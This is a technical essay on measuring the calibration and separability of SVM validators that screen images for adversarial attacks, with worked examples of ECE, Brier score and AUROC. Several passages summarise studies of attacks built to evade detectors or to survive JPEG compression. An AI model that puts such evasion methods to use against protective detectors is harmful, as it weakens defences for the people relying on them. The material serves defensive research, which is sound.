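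Converting SVM scores to probabilities can raise accuracy without changing the AUROC. Suppose 100 clean inputs score −3, while 60 adversarial inputs score −1 and 40 score +1. The sign of the score gives the right label for 140 of the 200 inputs, or 70%. A fitted curve crosses 0.5 somewhere between −3 and −1, so using a probability of 0.5 as the cutoff labels all 200 correctly. The AUROC is 1 before and after, because every adversarial input scores higher than every clean one and the curve preserves that order.

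A deeper problem with Dietterich's SVM was its linear boundary. Moving the threshold still left 21% of the inputs with the wrong label, but an SVM with a quadratic kernel, which allows a curved boundary, was 99% accurate.

### Far from the training data

A linear score measures an input's position only along the direction of w. In the two-feature example, where the score is the sum of the features minus 5, the inputs (4, 3) and (7, 0) both score +2. The first lies among the adversarial training examples, but the second, which has a lot of noise and no sharp edges, may resemble nothing in the training set. The curve with slope 2.31 gives both inputs a probability of 0.990.

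Platt recognized this limitation. In general, the probability also depends on the input's position in all the other directions, and an earlier method by Vapnik took them into account. But that method required solving a system of equations for every new input. Platt's curve avoids this computation by ignoring those directions.

Moving an input along w makes the problem worse, because the score has no upper limit. The stray dot at (40, 30) scores +65, which gives a probability less than 10⁻⁶⁵ below 1. Double-precision arithmetic rounds this to exactly 1, as it does for any score above about 16 on this curve. Confidence in "clean" approaches 1 in the same way when the input moves in the opposite direction.

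Remote inputs can still get a moderate confidence, but only by chance. With this curve, confidence is below 0.9 only if the score lies between −0.95 and +0.95. Inputs with such scores lie in a narrow strip along the boundary, and most remote inputs fall outside it.

With an RBF kernel, the score of a remote input approaches the constant b instead, so every remote input gets the same probability:

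p = 1 / (1 + exp(A·b + B))

This would reasonably express ignorance if it came to 0.5, but nothing in the training ensures that. The value of b depends on how the training examples are arranged. For example, the clean examples might nearly coincide, while nine adversarial examples lie far from them and from each other. Each adversarial example then resembles only itself, so its score is its own weight α plus b, and training sets this score to +1. The two groups must have equal total weight, so the clean examples have a total weight of 9α and a score of b − 9α, which training sets to −1. Solving the two equations gives α = 0.2 and b = 0.8.

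With a slope of 2.31 and B = 0, every remote input is then classified as adversarial with a confidence of 0.86. If the clean examples were scattered and the adversarial examples tightly clustered instead, b would be −0.8, and every remote input would be classified as clean with a confidence of 0.86, so the validator would let it through.

An input can count as remote without being bizarre. By default, scikit-learn sets γ to 1 divided by the product of the number of features and their variance. If the features are independent and have the same average and variance, two typical training inputs have a similarity of about exp(−2), or 0.14. An input twice that distance from the training inputs has a similarity to them of about exp(−8), or 0.0003, and contributions that small hardly move the score away from b.

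Dietterich lists a shortage of nearby training data as a threat to a classifier's competence, separate from ambiguous features and unreliable labels. He treats outlier detection and calibrated probabilities as separate approaches. His methods assume that the data distribution stays the same, apart from possible new categories, and he explicitly excludes inputs that someone has altered to fool the classifier.

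## What calibration measures show about separability

Suppose a validator's average confidence on a new batch of inputs is 0.97, but only half of its labels are right. Its probabilities are clearly wrong for this batch, but it may still be able to tell clean and adversarial inputs apart. Calibration measures compare probabilities with frequencies, so they don't measure separability, which depends on whether adversarial inputs score differently from clean ones.

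### Comparing confidence with accuracy

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(label is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Few inputs in a test set share the same confidence, so the usual method groups them by confidence into M bins of equal width, such as 0.9 to 1.0. For each bin Bₘ, acc(Bₘ) is the share of inputs labelled correctly and conf(Bₘ) is the average confidence. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. The points of a calibrated validator lie on the diagonal, and those of an overconfident one fall below it. The diagram does not show how many inputs each bin contains, so a point far from the diagonal may represent only a few inputs.

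Two numbers summarize the diagram. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each bin's gap by its share of the n inputs, and the maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

MCE = max |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

As an example, take a validator that screens 100 inputs, 50 of them adversarial, and gives only four different probabilities:

| Probability of "adversarial" | Inputs | Adversarial among them | Chosen label | Confidence | Correct labels |
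|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 | 8 | clean | 0.95 | 32 |
| 0.40 | 10 | 4 | clean | 0.60 | 6 |
| 0.60 | 10 | 6 | adversarial | 0.60 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 32 | adversarial | 0.95 | 32 |

Of the 20 labels with confidence 0.60, 12 are correct, so that bin has no gap. Of the 80 with confidence 0.95, 64 (80%) are correct, so the gap is 0.15. The ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12, and the MCE is 0.15. The MCE is useful when poor calibration in a single range of confidence could do harm, but a bin with one or two inputs can easily determine it.

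### Bins and sample size

Wide bins let opposite errors cancel. In an example from *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026), half the inputs get a probability of 1/4 and the other half 3/4, but the true probability is 1/2 for every input. Every prediction is therefore off by 1/4. If one bin covers all the inputs, the average prediction and the observed frequency are both 1/2, so the measured error is zero. With unlimited data, a binned ECE can be lower than the true calibration error but never higher.

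With limited data, the estimated calibration error can also be too high. Suppose a perfectly calibrated validator gives every input a probability close to 0.5. A bin of ten inputs will seldom contain exactly five adversarial ones, and the average gap between the adversarial fraction and the predicted probability is about 0.12. With 1,000 inputs per bin, the average gap falls to about 0.013. With one input per bin, it is 0.5, because each label is either 0 or 1. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual estimate as biased upwards.

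The best number of bins is a compromise between cancellation and noise. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, gives an example for forecasts of continuous quantities in which 5,000 test values allow at most 303 bins if the rates of false alarms and missed miscalibration are to total no more than 0.1. That limit doesn't carry over to validators, because he bins a different quantity, but the compromise is the same.

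A small difference in ECE between two validators may come only from the choice of bins. A validator chooses between two labels, so its confidence in the chosen one is never below 0.5, and half of the usual bins stay empty. A steep Platt curve also crowds most inputs into the top bin. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured the effect of such crowding on a language model that mostly reported confidences of 90, 95 or 100 out of 100. The model's ECE differed by up to about 13%, in relative terms, between 10 and 20 bins.

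No estimator avoids the problem completely. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives a theorem for a squared version of ECE. If a model's probabilities can take every value near 0.5, then any estimator is off by at least 0.125 on average for some distribution of the data, no matter how large the sample. The model's probabilities could alternate between too high and too low over steps too small for any sample to reveal. This worst case seems unlikely for a smooth curve fitted to SVM scores.

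Chatterjee and Barber's measure needs no bins. It sorts the inputs by probability, subtracts each probability from the label (1 for adversarial, 0 for clean), and averages the products of neighbouring differences. If the probabilities are right, positive and negative products cancel on average. If a validator gives 0.95 where the true frequency is 0.80, each difference averages −0.15 and the products average 0.0225. Berta and colleagues fit a recalibration map on part of the data and measure how much it reduces the loss on the rest. On average, neither method overstates the error, so either is a useful check on a high binned ECE.

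### Calibration of the chosen label

ECE can measure the calibration of the confidence in the chosen label, as Guo and colleagues define it, or of the probability of "adversarial", as Chatterjee and Barber do. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) calls calibration of the chosen label a slightly weaker condition, but the difference can matter a great deal for a validator.

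Suppose a validator gives 100 inputs a 0.1 probability of being adversarial, and none of them are. It gives another 100 a probability of 0.9, and 80 of them are. It labels the first group clean and the second adversarial, both with 0.9 confidence, and 90% of the 200 labels are correct, so the ECE on the chosen label is zero. The ECE on the probability of "adversarial" is 0.1, because both groups are off by 0.1. The validator is underconfident when it labels inputs clean and overconfident when it flags them, but these errors cancel in the first ECE because it pools the two labels.

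This error matters to an operator who blocks the flagged inputs. With the earlier losses of 9 units for blocking a clean input and 1 for missing an adversarial one, the average loss per flagged input is 1.8 units if the operator blocks them all and 0.8 if the operator lets them all through. If the bins mirror each other around 0.5, the ECE on the probability of "adversarial" is always at least as large as the other ECE, so it is safer to report.

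### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability of "adversarial" and the label:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here yᵢ is 1 for an adversarial input and 0 for a clean one. Lower is better, and the validator in the table scores 0.194. Berta and colleagues cite a general result by Bröcker (2009) that splits such a score into a calibration error and the uncertainty that would remain after perfect recalibration. For the Brier score, the remaining uncertainty splits further, which gives the traditional formula:

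Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = Σ (nₖ/n)(pₖ − oₖ)²
- resolution = Σ (nₖ/n)(oₖ − o)²
- uncertainty = o(1 − o)

The sums run over the distinct probabilities pₖ that the validator gives. There are nₖ inputs with probability pₖ, oₖ is the share of them that are adversarial, and o is the adversarial share of the whole set. Despite its name, the reliability term measures error, so its best value is zero. Resolution measures how much the shares oₖ differ from o, so it increases when the validator sorts inputs into mostly clean and mostly adversarial groups. Uncertainty depends only on the test set.

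For the validator in the table, the formula gives 0.018 − 0.074 + 0.25 = 0.194. Changing 0.05 to 0.20 and 0.95 to 0.80 would make every probability match its observed frequency. Reliability would fall to zero and resolution would stay the same, so the Brier score would fall to 0.176. No relabelling of the four groups would lower it further, because the groups are mixed. A lower score would require a validator that sorts the inputs differently.

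A poor Brier score can come from poor calibration or low resolution, and the score alone doesn't show which. A validator can have a better Brier score than another and still be worse calibrated, if its resolution is high enough.

### Perfect calibration without separation, and the reverse

When a validator gives many inputs the same probability, the AUROC counts each tie as half:

AUROC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ P(s₊ = s₋)

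where s₊ is the score of a random adversarial input and s₋ that of a random clean one. The 50 adversarial and 50 clean inputs in the table form 2,500 pairs. The adversarial input has the higher probability in 1,700 of them and ties in 560, so the AUROC is (1,700 + 280) / 2,500 = 0.79. Correcting the probabilities leaves it at 0.79, because the order stays the same.

The following four validators screen the same balanced set, and each gives one probability to all the adversarial inputs and one to all the clean ones. The ECE is calculated from the probability of the chosen label, using ten bins.

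| Validator | Probability for adversarial inputs | Probability for clean inputs | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 100% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 |
| C | 0.97 | 0.97 | 50% | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.98 | 0.96 | 50% | 0.97 | 0.47 | 1 |

Validator A assigns 0.5 to every input, and half of the inputs are adversarial, so it is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which ones are adversarial. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) notes more generally that a model can be calibrated without being close to the true classifier. Validator B labels every input correctly but has an ECE of 0.40 because its confidence is far too low. Selecting by ECE would therefore favor A, even though only B can detect adversarial inputs.

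Real classifiers can resemble B. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) trained the last layer of an image classifier for only 50 steps. The classifier labelled 79.3% of the images correctly, but its average confidence was 25.5%.

It is also easy to change confidence without changing separability. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) divided the raw outputs of a two-class text classifier by a constant, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. Its accuracy on film reviews stayed at 88.96%, while its average confidence changed from 97.08% to 99.98% at a low temperature and 50.00007% at a high one. Since dividing by a positive constant keeps the order of the reviews, all three versions separate the two classes equally well.

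Validators C and D match the batch at the start of this section. They have the same accuracy, average confidence and ECE, and both label every input adversarial. C's probabilities can't be used to separate adversarial inputs from the rest, but raising D's threshold to 0.97 would make all its labels correct. The Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.471 for C and 0.461 for D, but their components differ, since C has a resolution of zero and D has the maximum of 0.25.

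### What low accuracy at high confidence proves

Calibration and accuracy are connected in one way. If a validator is calibrated, then among inputs with confidence p, a share p of the labels is correct. Averaging over all inputs gives

P(correct) = E[P(correct | confidence)] = E[confidence]

so a calibrated validator's expected accuracy equals its average confidence. If the two differ by more than chance allows, the validator is not calibrated for these data. With 200 inputs at a confidence of 0.97, chance typically moves the accuracy by about one percentage point. A gap of 47 points is conclusive, and the ECE must be at least as large as the gap.

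A validator's average confidence can equal its accuracy even when it is poorly calibrated. If it gets 80 of 100 labels right at confidence 0.6 and another 80 of 100 right at confidence 1.0, its accuracy and average confidence are both 0.8, but its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.2.

The two classes may still be separable when accuracy is low, as validator D shows. Accuracy depends on one threshold, and the inputs may all have moved to the same side of it without the two classes mixing.

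High confidence guarantees separability if the validator is calibrated and the set is balanced. An average confidence of 0.97 then means an accuracy of 97%. Suppose the validator catches a share t of the adversarial inputs and passes a share c of the clean ones. It ranks at least t × c of all adversarial-clean pairs correctly, because in those pairs the adversarial input is above the threshold and the clean one is below it. Since t and c average 0.97, their product is at least 0.94, and so is the AUROC. High confidence does not guarantee separability on an unbalanced set. If 97% of inputs are clean, a validator that gives every input a 0.03 probability of being adversarial is calibrated and has a confidence of 0.97, but its AUROC is 0.5.

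### Three tests for a failed validator

When accuracy has fallen but confidence has stayed high, three tests can locate the failure. All three need new labelled inputs, preferably half clean and half adversarial. They are ordered from least to most work, and each allows more of the validator to change than the one before.

1. Compute the AUROC of the old SVM's scores on the new inputs.
2. Recalibrate on part of the new inputs and measure accuracy on the rest.
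3. Train a new SVM on part of the new inputs, with the same features and kernel, and measure its accuracy on the rest.

| AUROC of old scores | Accuracy after recalibration | Accuracy of retrained SVM | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 1 | high | not needed | The order survived, and only the threshold and probabilities were wrong |
| near 0.5 | near 50% | high | The features still separate the classes, but the old boundary does not |
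| near 0.5 | near 50% | near 50% | This kind of SVM finds no separation in these features |
| near 0 | high, if the map can fall | not needed | The scores separate the classes in reverse |

The AUROC should come from the raw scores, because high probabilities can round to 1 and create ties. Its margin of error also matters, because with 100 inputs in each group, an uninformative score will still give an AUROC between about 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of tests. Intermediate results are common, and recalibration then shows how much accuracy the old scores can still support.

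The old scores can separate the classes even when their AUROC is near 0.5, though an AUROC that low usually means they are useless. Suppose half of the adversarial inputs score −3, the other half +3, and all the clean inputs 0. The AUROC is 0.5, yet the size of the score, ignoring its sign, separates the classes perfectly. Platt scaling and isotonic regression cannot use this pattern because their curves never change direction. Histogram binning, as Guo and colleagues describe it, can use the pattern because it divides the old outputs into bins and gives each bin its observed frequency as the new probability. Using it in the second test makes the result more informative.

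The second test should measure accuracy as well as ECE. If the scores carry no information, recalibration on a balanced set gives every input a probability near 0.5. ECE then drops from, say, 0.47 to almost zero, but the validator has only changed from C to A. Its low confidence now matches its accuracy, and an operator can act on that, but detection has not improved.

If the third test succeeds, the new inputs are still separable and the old SVM had learned the wrong boundary for them. A failure is harder to interpret because it applies only to the features, kernel, settings and amount of training data used. For instance, Dietterich's linear SVM did far worse than an SVM with a quadratic kernel on the same data.

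Kalita and Singh use the fact that no score computed from a given set of features can have a higher AUROC than the true probability of the class given those features. Nobody knows that probability, so an SVM's low AUROC doesn't show how well another classifier could do with the same features. Inseparability becomes more plausible if several kernels and a different type of classifier also fail. Even then, the conclusion covers only the chosen features, because computing them may have discarded whatever distinguished the inputs.

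### Scores that point the wrong way

An AUROC far below 0.5 means that the score separates the two classes well but ranks them in the wrong order. Kalita and Singh measured such a case in October 2026, using the protected model's confidence as a detector on the common assumption that low confidence signals a problem. They ran PGD attacks on 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, without trying to evade detection.

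| Largest change to a pixel (out of 255) | AUROC of the protected model's confidence | AUROC of embedding drift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.370 | 0.914 |
| 4 | 0.105 | 0.936 |
| 8 | 0.023 | 0.888 |

The attack makes the network very confident in its wrong answer, so the attacked images looked safer than the clean ones, and more so as the attack grew stronger. Treating high confidence as the warning sign would change the last value from 0.023 to 0.977.

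Refitting Platt scaling on the new data makes this reversal automatically, because the slope can change sign. Isotonic regression that only allows rising curves can't make the reversal, so if every adversarial input scores below every clean one, it gives all inputs the same probability.

Reversing the score is risky, though. On the same networks, low confidence was a good sign of unfamiliar images, with an AUROC of 0.890 for house numbers and 0.853 for CIFAR-100. A reversed detector would miss most of these images, and probably also low-confidence attacks like DeepFool. A pooled test can hide this conflict completely. If a score has an AUROC of 0.98 on half of the adversarial inputs and 0.02 on the other half, the overall AUROC is 0.5.

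Embedding drift, the other measure in the table, is how far the network's internal representation of an image moves under six mild changes, such as blur and a two-degree rotation. It separated the same attacked images well and in the expected direction. Someone who tested only the protected model's confidence at the smallest limit, where the AUROC was 0.370, might have concluded that these attacks were hard to detect.

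Attackers can also reverse a score on purpose. Kalita and Singh tested a related detector that measures how stable the network's answer is under the six changes. When they designed attacks to keep the answer stable, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.09 with a pixel limit of 4 and to 0.05 with a limit of 8. At those limits, however, only 6% and 9% of these attacks changed the network's label, compared with 98% and 100% of ordinary attacks.

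### Calibration for each attack

Pooling attacks can also hide calibration errors. Suppose a validator has a confidence of 0.8 in every label it gives. It gets all 100 labels right in a test with one attack and 60 of 100 right in a test with another. Over both tests, 160 of 200 labels are right, so the pooled ECE is zero, even though the ECE for each attack is 0.2. If the next batch contains only the second attack, the validator will be overconfident by 20 points.

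*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) reports calibration for each type of input. Its validator measures how unstable the protected model's behaviour is when an image changes slightly, and labels each image as clean or as one of five kinds of attack. The validator is not an SVM, but the same calibration measures apply.

| Input | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 1.8% |
| FGSM | 0.961 | 5.4% |
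| PGD | 0.942 | 6.1% |
| Patch (one altered region) | 0.910 | 5.9% |
| Functional (altered texture or material) | 0.894 | 6.5% |
| Geometric (rotation, scaling or warping) | 0.883 | 6.7% |

The ECE on each attack is at least three times the ECE on clean images. ECE doesn't always fall as AUROC rises, since PGD is easier to detect than patches but has a slightly higher ECE. The overall ECE is 1.6%, lower than any of the six individual ECEs, so a reader who saw only that figure would expect much better-calibrated probabilities under attack than the validator provides.

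Cancellation could explain the low overall figure, but the overall results also probably come from a different mix of inputs than the test set described. Squared errors cannot cancel, so the overall Brier score must equal the weighted average of the scores for each type. The described test set has 10,000 images of each of the six types, which gives an average of 0.120. The reported overall score is 0.089, which would require about 95% of the images to be clean.

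The separate figures can also be misleading, because even a perfectly calibrated validator can have a high ECE on adversarial inputs alone. Suppose a validator gives 100 inputs a 0.8 probability of being adversarial, and 80 of them are. It gives another 60 inputs a probability of zero, and all of them are clean. Its overall ECE is zero, but on the 80 adversarial inputs its confidence is 0.8 and its accuracy is 100%, so its ECE on those inputs is 0.2. To avoid this, one can combine each attack's inputs with the same clean inputs in the same proportion, and compute the ECE and the AUROC separately for each combination.

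## Why accuracy can collapse while confidence stays high

Before an image reaches the validator, software often compresses it to save bandwidth, resizes it to fit the protected model or smooths it to remove noise. These transformations change the features and therefore the SVM's score, but the curve that turns scores into probabilities stays as it was originally fitted.

### How a transformation moves the score

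Let x be an image, T(x) its transformed version and φ(x) the features that the validator computes from x. A linear SVM gives the original the score w·φ(x) + b and the transformed version the score w·φ(T(x)) + b. Subtracting one from the other removes b:

f(T(x)) = f(x) + w·(φ(T(x)) − φ(x))

The second term, the shift, measures how far the features move along w, the only direction that affects a linear score.

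In the earlier example with two features, fine-grained noise and edge sharpness, w is (1, 1). Suppose smoothing moves an adversarial input from (4, 3) to (1.5, 1.5). Its score shifts by −4, from +2 to −2. A clean input at (1, 2) has less noise to remove and moves to (0.5, 1.2), which lowers its score from −2 to −3.3. The validator now labels both inputs clean. On the curve fitted earlier, which has a slope of 2.31, its confidence in the wrong label for the adversarial input is 0.990, the same as its confidence in the right label before smoothing. The confidence stays high because the curve was fitted to held-out inputs from before smoothing, when every input that scored −2 was clean.

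Small changes to many features can add up to a large shift in an SVM's score. If an SVM has 10,000 features, each with a weight of +0.04 or −0.04, changing every feature by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by 10,000 × 0.04 × 0.01 = 4. If the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the typical shift is 0.04. Smoothing removes fine detail from every image, so its effects can add up if the weights respond to fine detail. Random noise of the same size is much less likely to shift the score far.

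### Two failures with the same accuracy

In the running example, 100 clean inputs score −2 and 100 adversarial inputs score +2. In case A, a transformation raises the clean scores by 3.6 and lowers the adversarial scores by 0.4, so all 200 inputs score +1.6 and the difference between the groups disappears. In case B, another transformation adds 2.5 to every score.

| | Clean scores | Adversarial scores | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
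|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −2 | +2 | 100% | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Case A | +1.6 | +1.6 | 50% | 0.976 | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.5 |
| Case B | +0.5 | +4.5 | 50% | 0.880 | 0.380 | 0.289 | 1 |

The SVM flags every input in both cases, so half of its labels are right. In case A, clean and adversarial inputs have identical scores, so no threshold can separate them. In case B, any threshold between +0.5 and +4.5 would label all 200 inputs correctly.

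The ECE is lower in case B because the clean scores happen to fall at +0.5, close enough to the boundary that the mistakes have a confidence of only 0.76. If a larger shift raised every score by 4, the clean inputs would score +2, and average confidence would be 0.995, slightly higher than before the transformation. The ECE would be 0.495, worse than in case A, although the AUROC would still be 1. An operator who monitors average confidence would miss this shift, though they might notice the smaller one.

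If all the scores had the opposite sign, the figures would be the same, but the result would be more dangerous because the validator would let every adversarial input through instead of flagging every clean one.

Scores can also scatter, because compression changes a detailed photograph more than a plain one. Suppose the score shifts average zero and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4, twice the distance from each group to the boundary. Accuracy falls to 69% and the AUROC to 0.76, while average confidence is 0.95. With a standard deviation of 20, accuracy is 54% and the AUROC is 0.56, but average confidence rises back to 0.99 because most scores then land far from the boundary on either side.

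With an RBF kernel, a strong transformation can move both groups so far from the training inputs that all their scores approach the constant b. The result is close to case A, even though the transformed images may still look quite different from one another.

### Why detectors are especially sensitive

The protected model recognizes a stop sign by its shape and colour, which moderate compression hardly affects. But the validator may have to detect a perturbation that changes each pixel by 1%, and compression discards differences of that size. JPEG compression splits an image into small blocks, represents each as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern, usually more roughly for the fine ones. Smoothing averages neighbouring pixels, so a rise of 0.01 in one pixel cancels a fall of 0.01 in the next. Shrinking an image has much the same effect. A validator that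 takes the output of the protected model's first layer as its input, like the one by Chen and colleagues, cannot use anything these operations have removed.

Researchers have also used these operations to defend against attacks. *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tests five of them on attacked ImageNet photographs, including JPEG compression and rounding each pixel to 3 bits. Without a transformation, the attacks nearly always succeeded. When the researchers cut 30 random crops from each photograph, enlarged them and averaged the network's predictions, the network classified 40% to 60% of the attacked photographs correctly, compared with 76% for unattacked photographs. The attacks in this test were not adapted to the defence.

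Rounding to 3 bits shows why such a defence removes only part of an attack. It leaves eight brightness levels, about 0.14 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. A pixel at 0.45 and its attacked version at 0.46 both become 0.43, so the change disappears. But 0.495 becomes 0.43 while 0.505 becomes 0.57, so a difference of 0.01 grows to 0.14. If brightness is evenly spread, a change of 0.01 disappears in about 93% of pixels and grows in the other 7%. A validator that learned to detect small changes everywhere would then receive large changes in a few places.

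The two groups can also become more alike because clean images start to resemble attacked ones. In *Enhancing Transformation-Based Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks with a Distribution Classifier*, Kou, Lee and colleagues (2019) attacked a network that reads handwritten digits. They replaced random pixels with nearby ones, ran 100 such versions of each image through the network and compared the output probabilities. The more pixels they replaced, the more the outputs for clean and attacked images resembled each other. With 300 replacements the outputs still differed between digits, but with 800 even those differences seemed to be gone. For the digit 8, the procedure corrected the answer for 24% of the attacked images but made it wrong for 22% of the clean ones, and the wrong answers were the same digits in both groups.

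Kou and colleagues did not test a validator on these outputs, but the SVMs of Monteiro and colleagues and of Gorbett and Blanchard use output probabilities as features, and a transformation like this would probably make those features less informative.

Operators who compress images as a defence have a reason to compress them heavily. In *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025), lower JPEG quality protected better against strong attacks but reduced accuracy on unaltered images. The best compromise was a quality of 25, far below the 75 that Guo and colleagues used. If the validator runs after that compression, it can use only whatever trace of the attack remains.

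### When the transformed input may be harmless

If compression removes enough of the perturbation, the protected model works normally again. The input is still adversarial because someone altered it on purpose, but letting it through does no harm. The SVM's low accuracy on transformed adversarial inputs is therefore hard to interpret until someone runs the protected model on the same inputs and checks its answers and how much computation it uses.

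The result can depend on the strength of the compression. *DRIFT* (2026) describes an attack that uses a patch in the camera image to disrupt a robot's control model. At JPEG qualities of 75 or more, the attack still succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases on two of the four groups of simulated tasks. Below a quality of about 50 to 60, success fell to between 0% and 12% on three of the groups. But an attacker can prepare for compression by building it into the attack, which raised success from 2% to 28.7% at a quality of 50.

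Attacks that increase a system's computation can also partly survive added noise or smoothing. *AESOP* (2026) describes one against a traffic-monitoring system in which one network finds vehicles and another locates their licence plates. The altered image makes the first network report many vehicles that are not there. One attacked image among 100 raised the number of licence-plate checks from 64 to about 1,000. Adding noise to the images reduced the number to 242, and smoothing reduced it to 364. That was still about four to six times the normal work, so "adversarial" was still the correct label. *AESOP* also reports a test of an SVM filter, but as a separate defence rather than on the noisy or smoothed images.

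Whether a fourfold increase counts as harm depends on the system. Gu and colleagues list several conditions, including how much slack the system has, whether existing limits cut the work off and whether delays accumulate. The same increase could go unnoticed on an idle server but drain the battery of a remote sensor. A test that labels inputs by their effect therefore needs a stated limit on the increase, and changing that limit would change the validator's measured accuracy.

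### SVM validators after compression and smoothing

None of the SVM studies discussed so far reports accuracy, confidence and calibration error for the same validator before and after a transformation. The closest test is in *SoK* (Rathnasuriya, Li and colleagues, 2025), a review of attacks that increase the computation neural networks need. They applied JPEG compression and smoothing to clean and adversarial images, and measured both how well SVMs detected the attacks and how the protected models performed on the transformed images. The conference slides by Rathnasuriya and colleagues give accuracy and some confidence figures, but no ECE or AUROC.

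The SVMs' accuracy on untransformed images ranged from 51% to 85.6%, so some were weak even without transformations. One SVM, which screened images for a captioning model called MobileNet+RNN, correctly labelled 64.6% of the clean images and 64.5% of the adversarial ones. After JPEG compression, it correctly labelled 87.3% of the clean images but only 29.1% of the adversarial ones, and its confidence on the adversarial ones rose.

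Most of the fall from 64.5% to 29.1% seems to be a shift towards "clean", like case B with the sign reversed. On equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, accuracy would fall only from about 65% to 58%. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, these rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.70 before compression and 0.66 after it. The slides attribute the failures to overconfidence and poor separability. This model's separability was apparently already poor before compression.

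Smoothing harmed the SVM for another captioning model, ResNet+LSTM, even more. The SVM detected only 1.8% of the smoothed adversarial images, with an average confidence of 0.909. An ECE computed on adversarial inputs alone can mislead, but these two figures also set limits for a test set that is half clean and half adversarial. Even if the SVM labelled every smoothed clean image correctly, its accuracy would be (100% + 1.8%) / 2 = 50.9%. Its average confidence would be at least (0.909 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.70, since confidence can't fall below 0.5 with two labels. The SVM would therefore be overconfident by at least 19 percentage points, and its ECE would be at least that large.

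The AUROC is harder to determine. According to the slides, smoothing barely changed the detection results for clean inputs. If accuracy on them stayed at or below 85.6%, the SVM flagged at least 14% of the smoothed clean images and only 1.8% of the smoothed adversarial ones. It would then have misordered at least 14% of clean–adversarial pairs, so the AUROC could not exceed about 0.86. That rules out the perfect order of case B, but the SVM's scores could still separate clean from adversarial inputs well enough to be useful. The public files for *SoK* (2025) include code for the transformation and detection tests, so other researchers could calculate the missing measures.

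The missed attacks were not equally serious for the protected models. In one captioning test, the attack lengthened the average caption from 10.7 to 62 tokens (words or parts of words). JPEG compression brought the length back to 11, so missing a compressed image would add almost no computation. But the captions were still poor. The attack had lowered their BLEU score, which measures overlap with human-written captions, from 0.16 to zero, and compression raised it only to 0.077.

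Smoothing shortened the captions only slightly. If it shortened ResNet+LSTM's captions just as little, the SVM let through nearly all of the attacks while they still took a lot of computation to process.

JPEG compression did not restore the savings in computation in every case. The tested version of ResNet56 can stop early on easy images. The attack reduced its accuracy from 78% to 20% and its efficacy, a measure of how well stopping early saves computation, from 0.54 to 0.01. Compression restored accuracy to 52% but efficacy only to 0.08. Smoothing worked better, restoring accuracy to 57% and efficacy to 0.33. Neither transformation noticeably affected the network's performance on clean images, so the protected model may depend little on the details that a validator needs.

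### A detector of AI-generated images

Calibration can also worsen without an attacker. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues examined this for neural networks in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth cite it in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) as evidence that changes in the data can seriously damage calibration. Their own study combines such changes with an attack.

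Their main detector labels images real or synthetic by applying a linear classifier to features from CLIP, a pretrained image model. Unlike an SVM validator, it does not screen inputs for another model. Because its classifier is linear, its raw score follows the same shift formula as a linear SVM's. Its labels are less ambiguous than a validator's, because a synthetic image is still synthetic after compression.

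Budhkar and colleagues altered synthetic images so that the detector would mistake them for real ones. They confined the changes to a strip covering 22% of the image's height and limited each pixel's change to about 6% of the brightness range. They also designed the alterations to survive resizing, compression and screenshot-like distortion. The results do not show how those transformations alone would have affected the detector.

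| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.992 | 0.820 |
| AUROC | 0.997 | 0.938 |
| Synthetic images labelled real | 1.0% | 35.6% |
| ECE | 0.167 | 0.251 |

The first three rows come from the same test slice, with the altered strip at the bottom of the image. The detector missed over a third of the synthetic images but still ranked about 94% of real–synthetic pairs correctly, as measured by AUROC. Much of the separability remained, as in case B.

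The ECE values come from a separate set of results, and Budhkar and colleagues do not state whether those results cover the same slice. This matters because their results vary considerably. In another comparison, an attack tailored to each image made the detector label 78% of synthetic images as real, yet the reported accuracy was 88.5%. With that many misses, accuracy on the balanced dataset they describe could not have exceeded 61%.

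If the ECE values do belong to the same slice, overconfidence cannot fully explain either of them. Before the attack, accuracy was 0.992, and confidence cannot exceed 1, so overconfidence can contribute at most 0.008 to the ECE. The other 0.159 or more must be underconfidence, with the detector almost always right but only about 0.83 confident on average. After the attack, overconfidence can contribute at most 0.180 of the 0.251.

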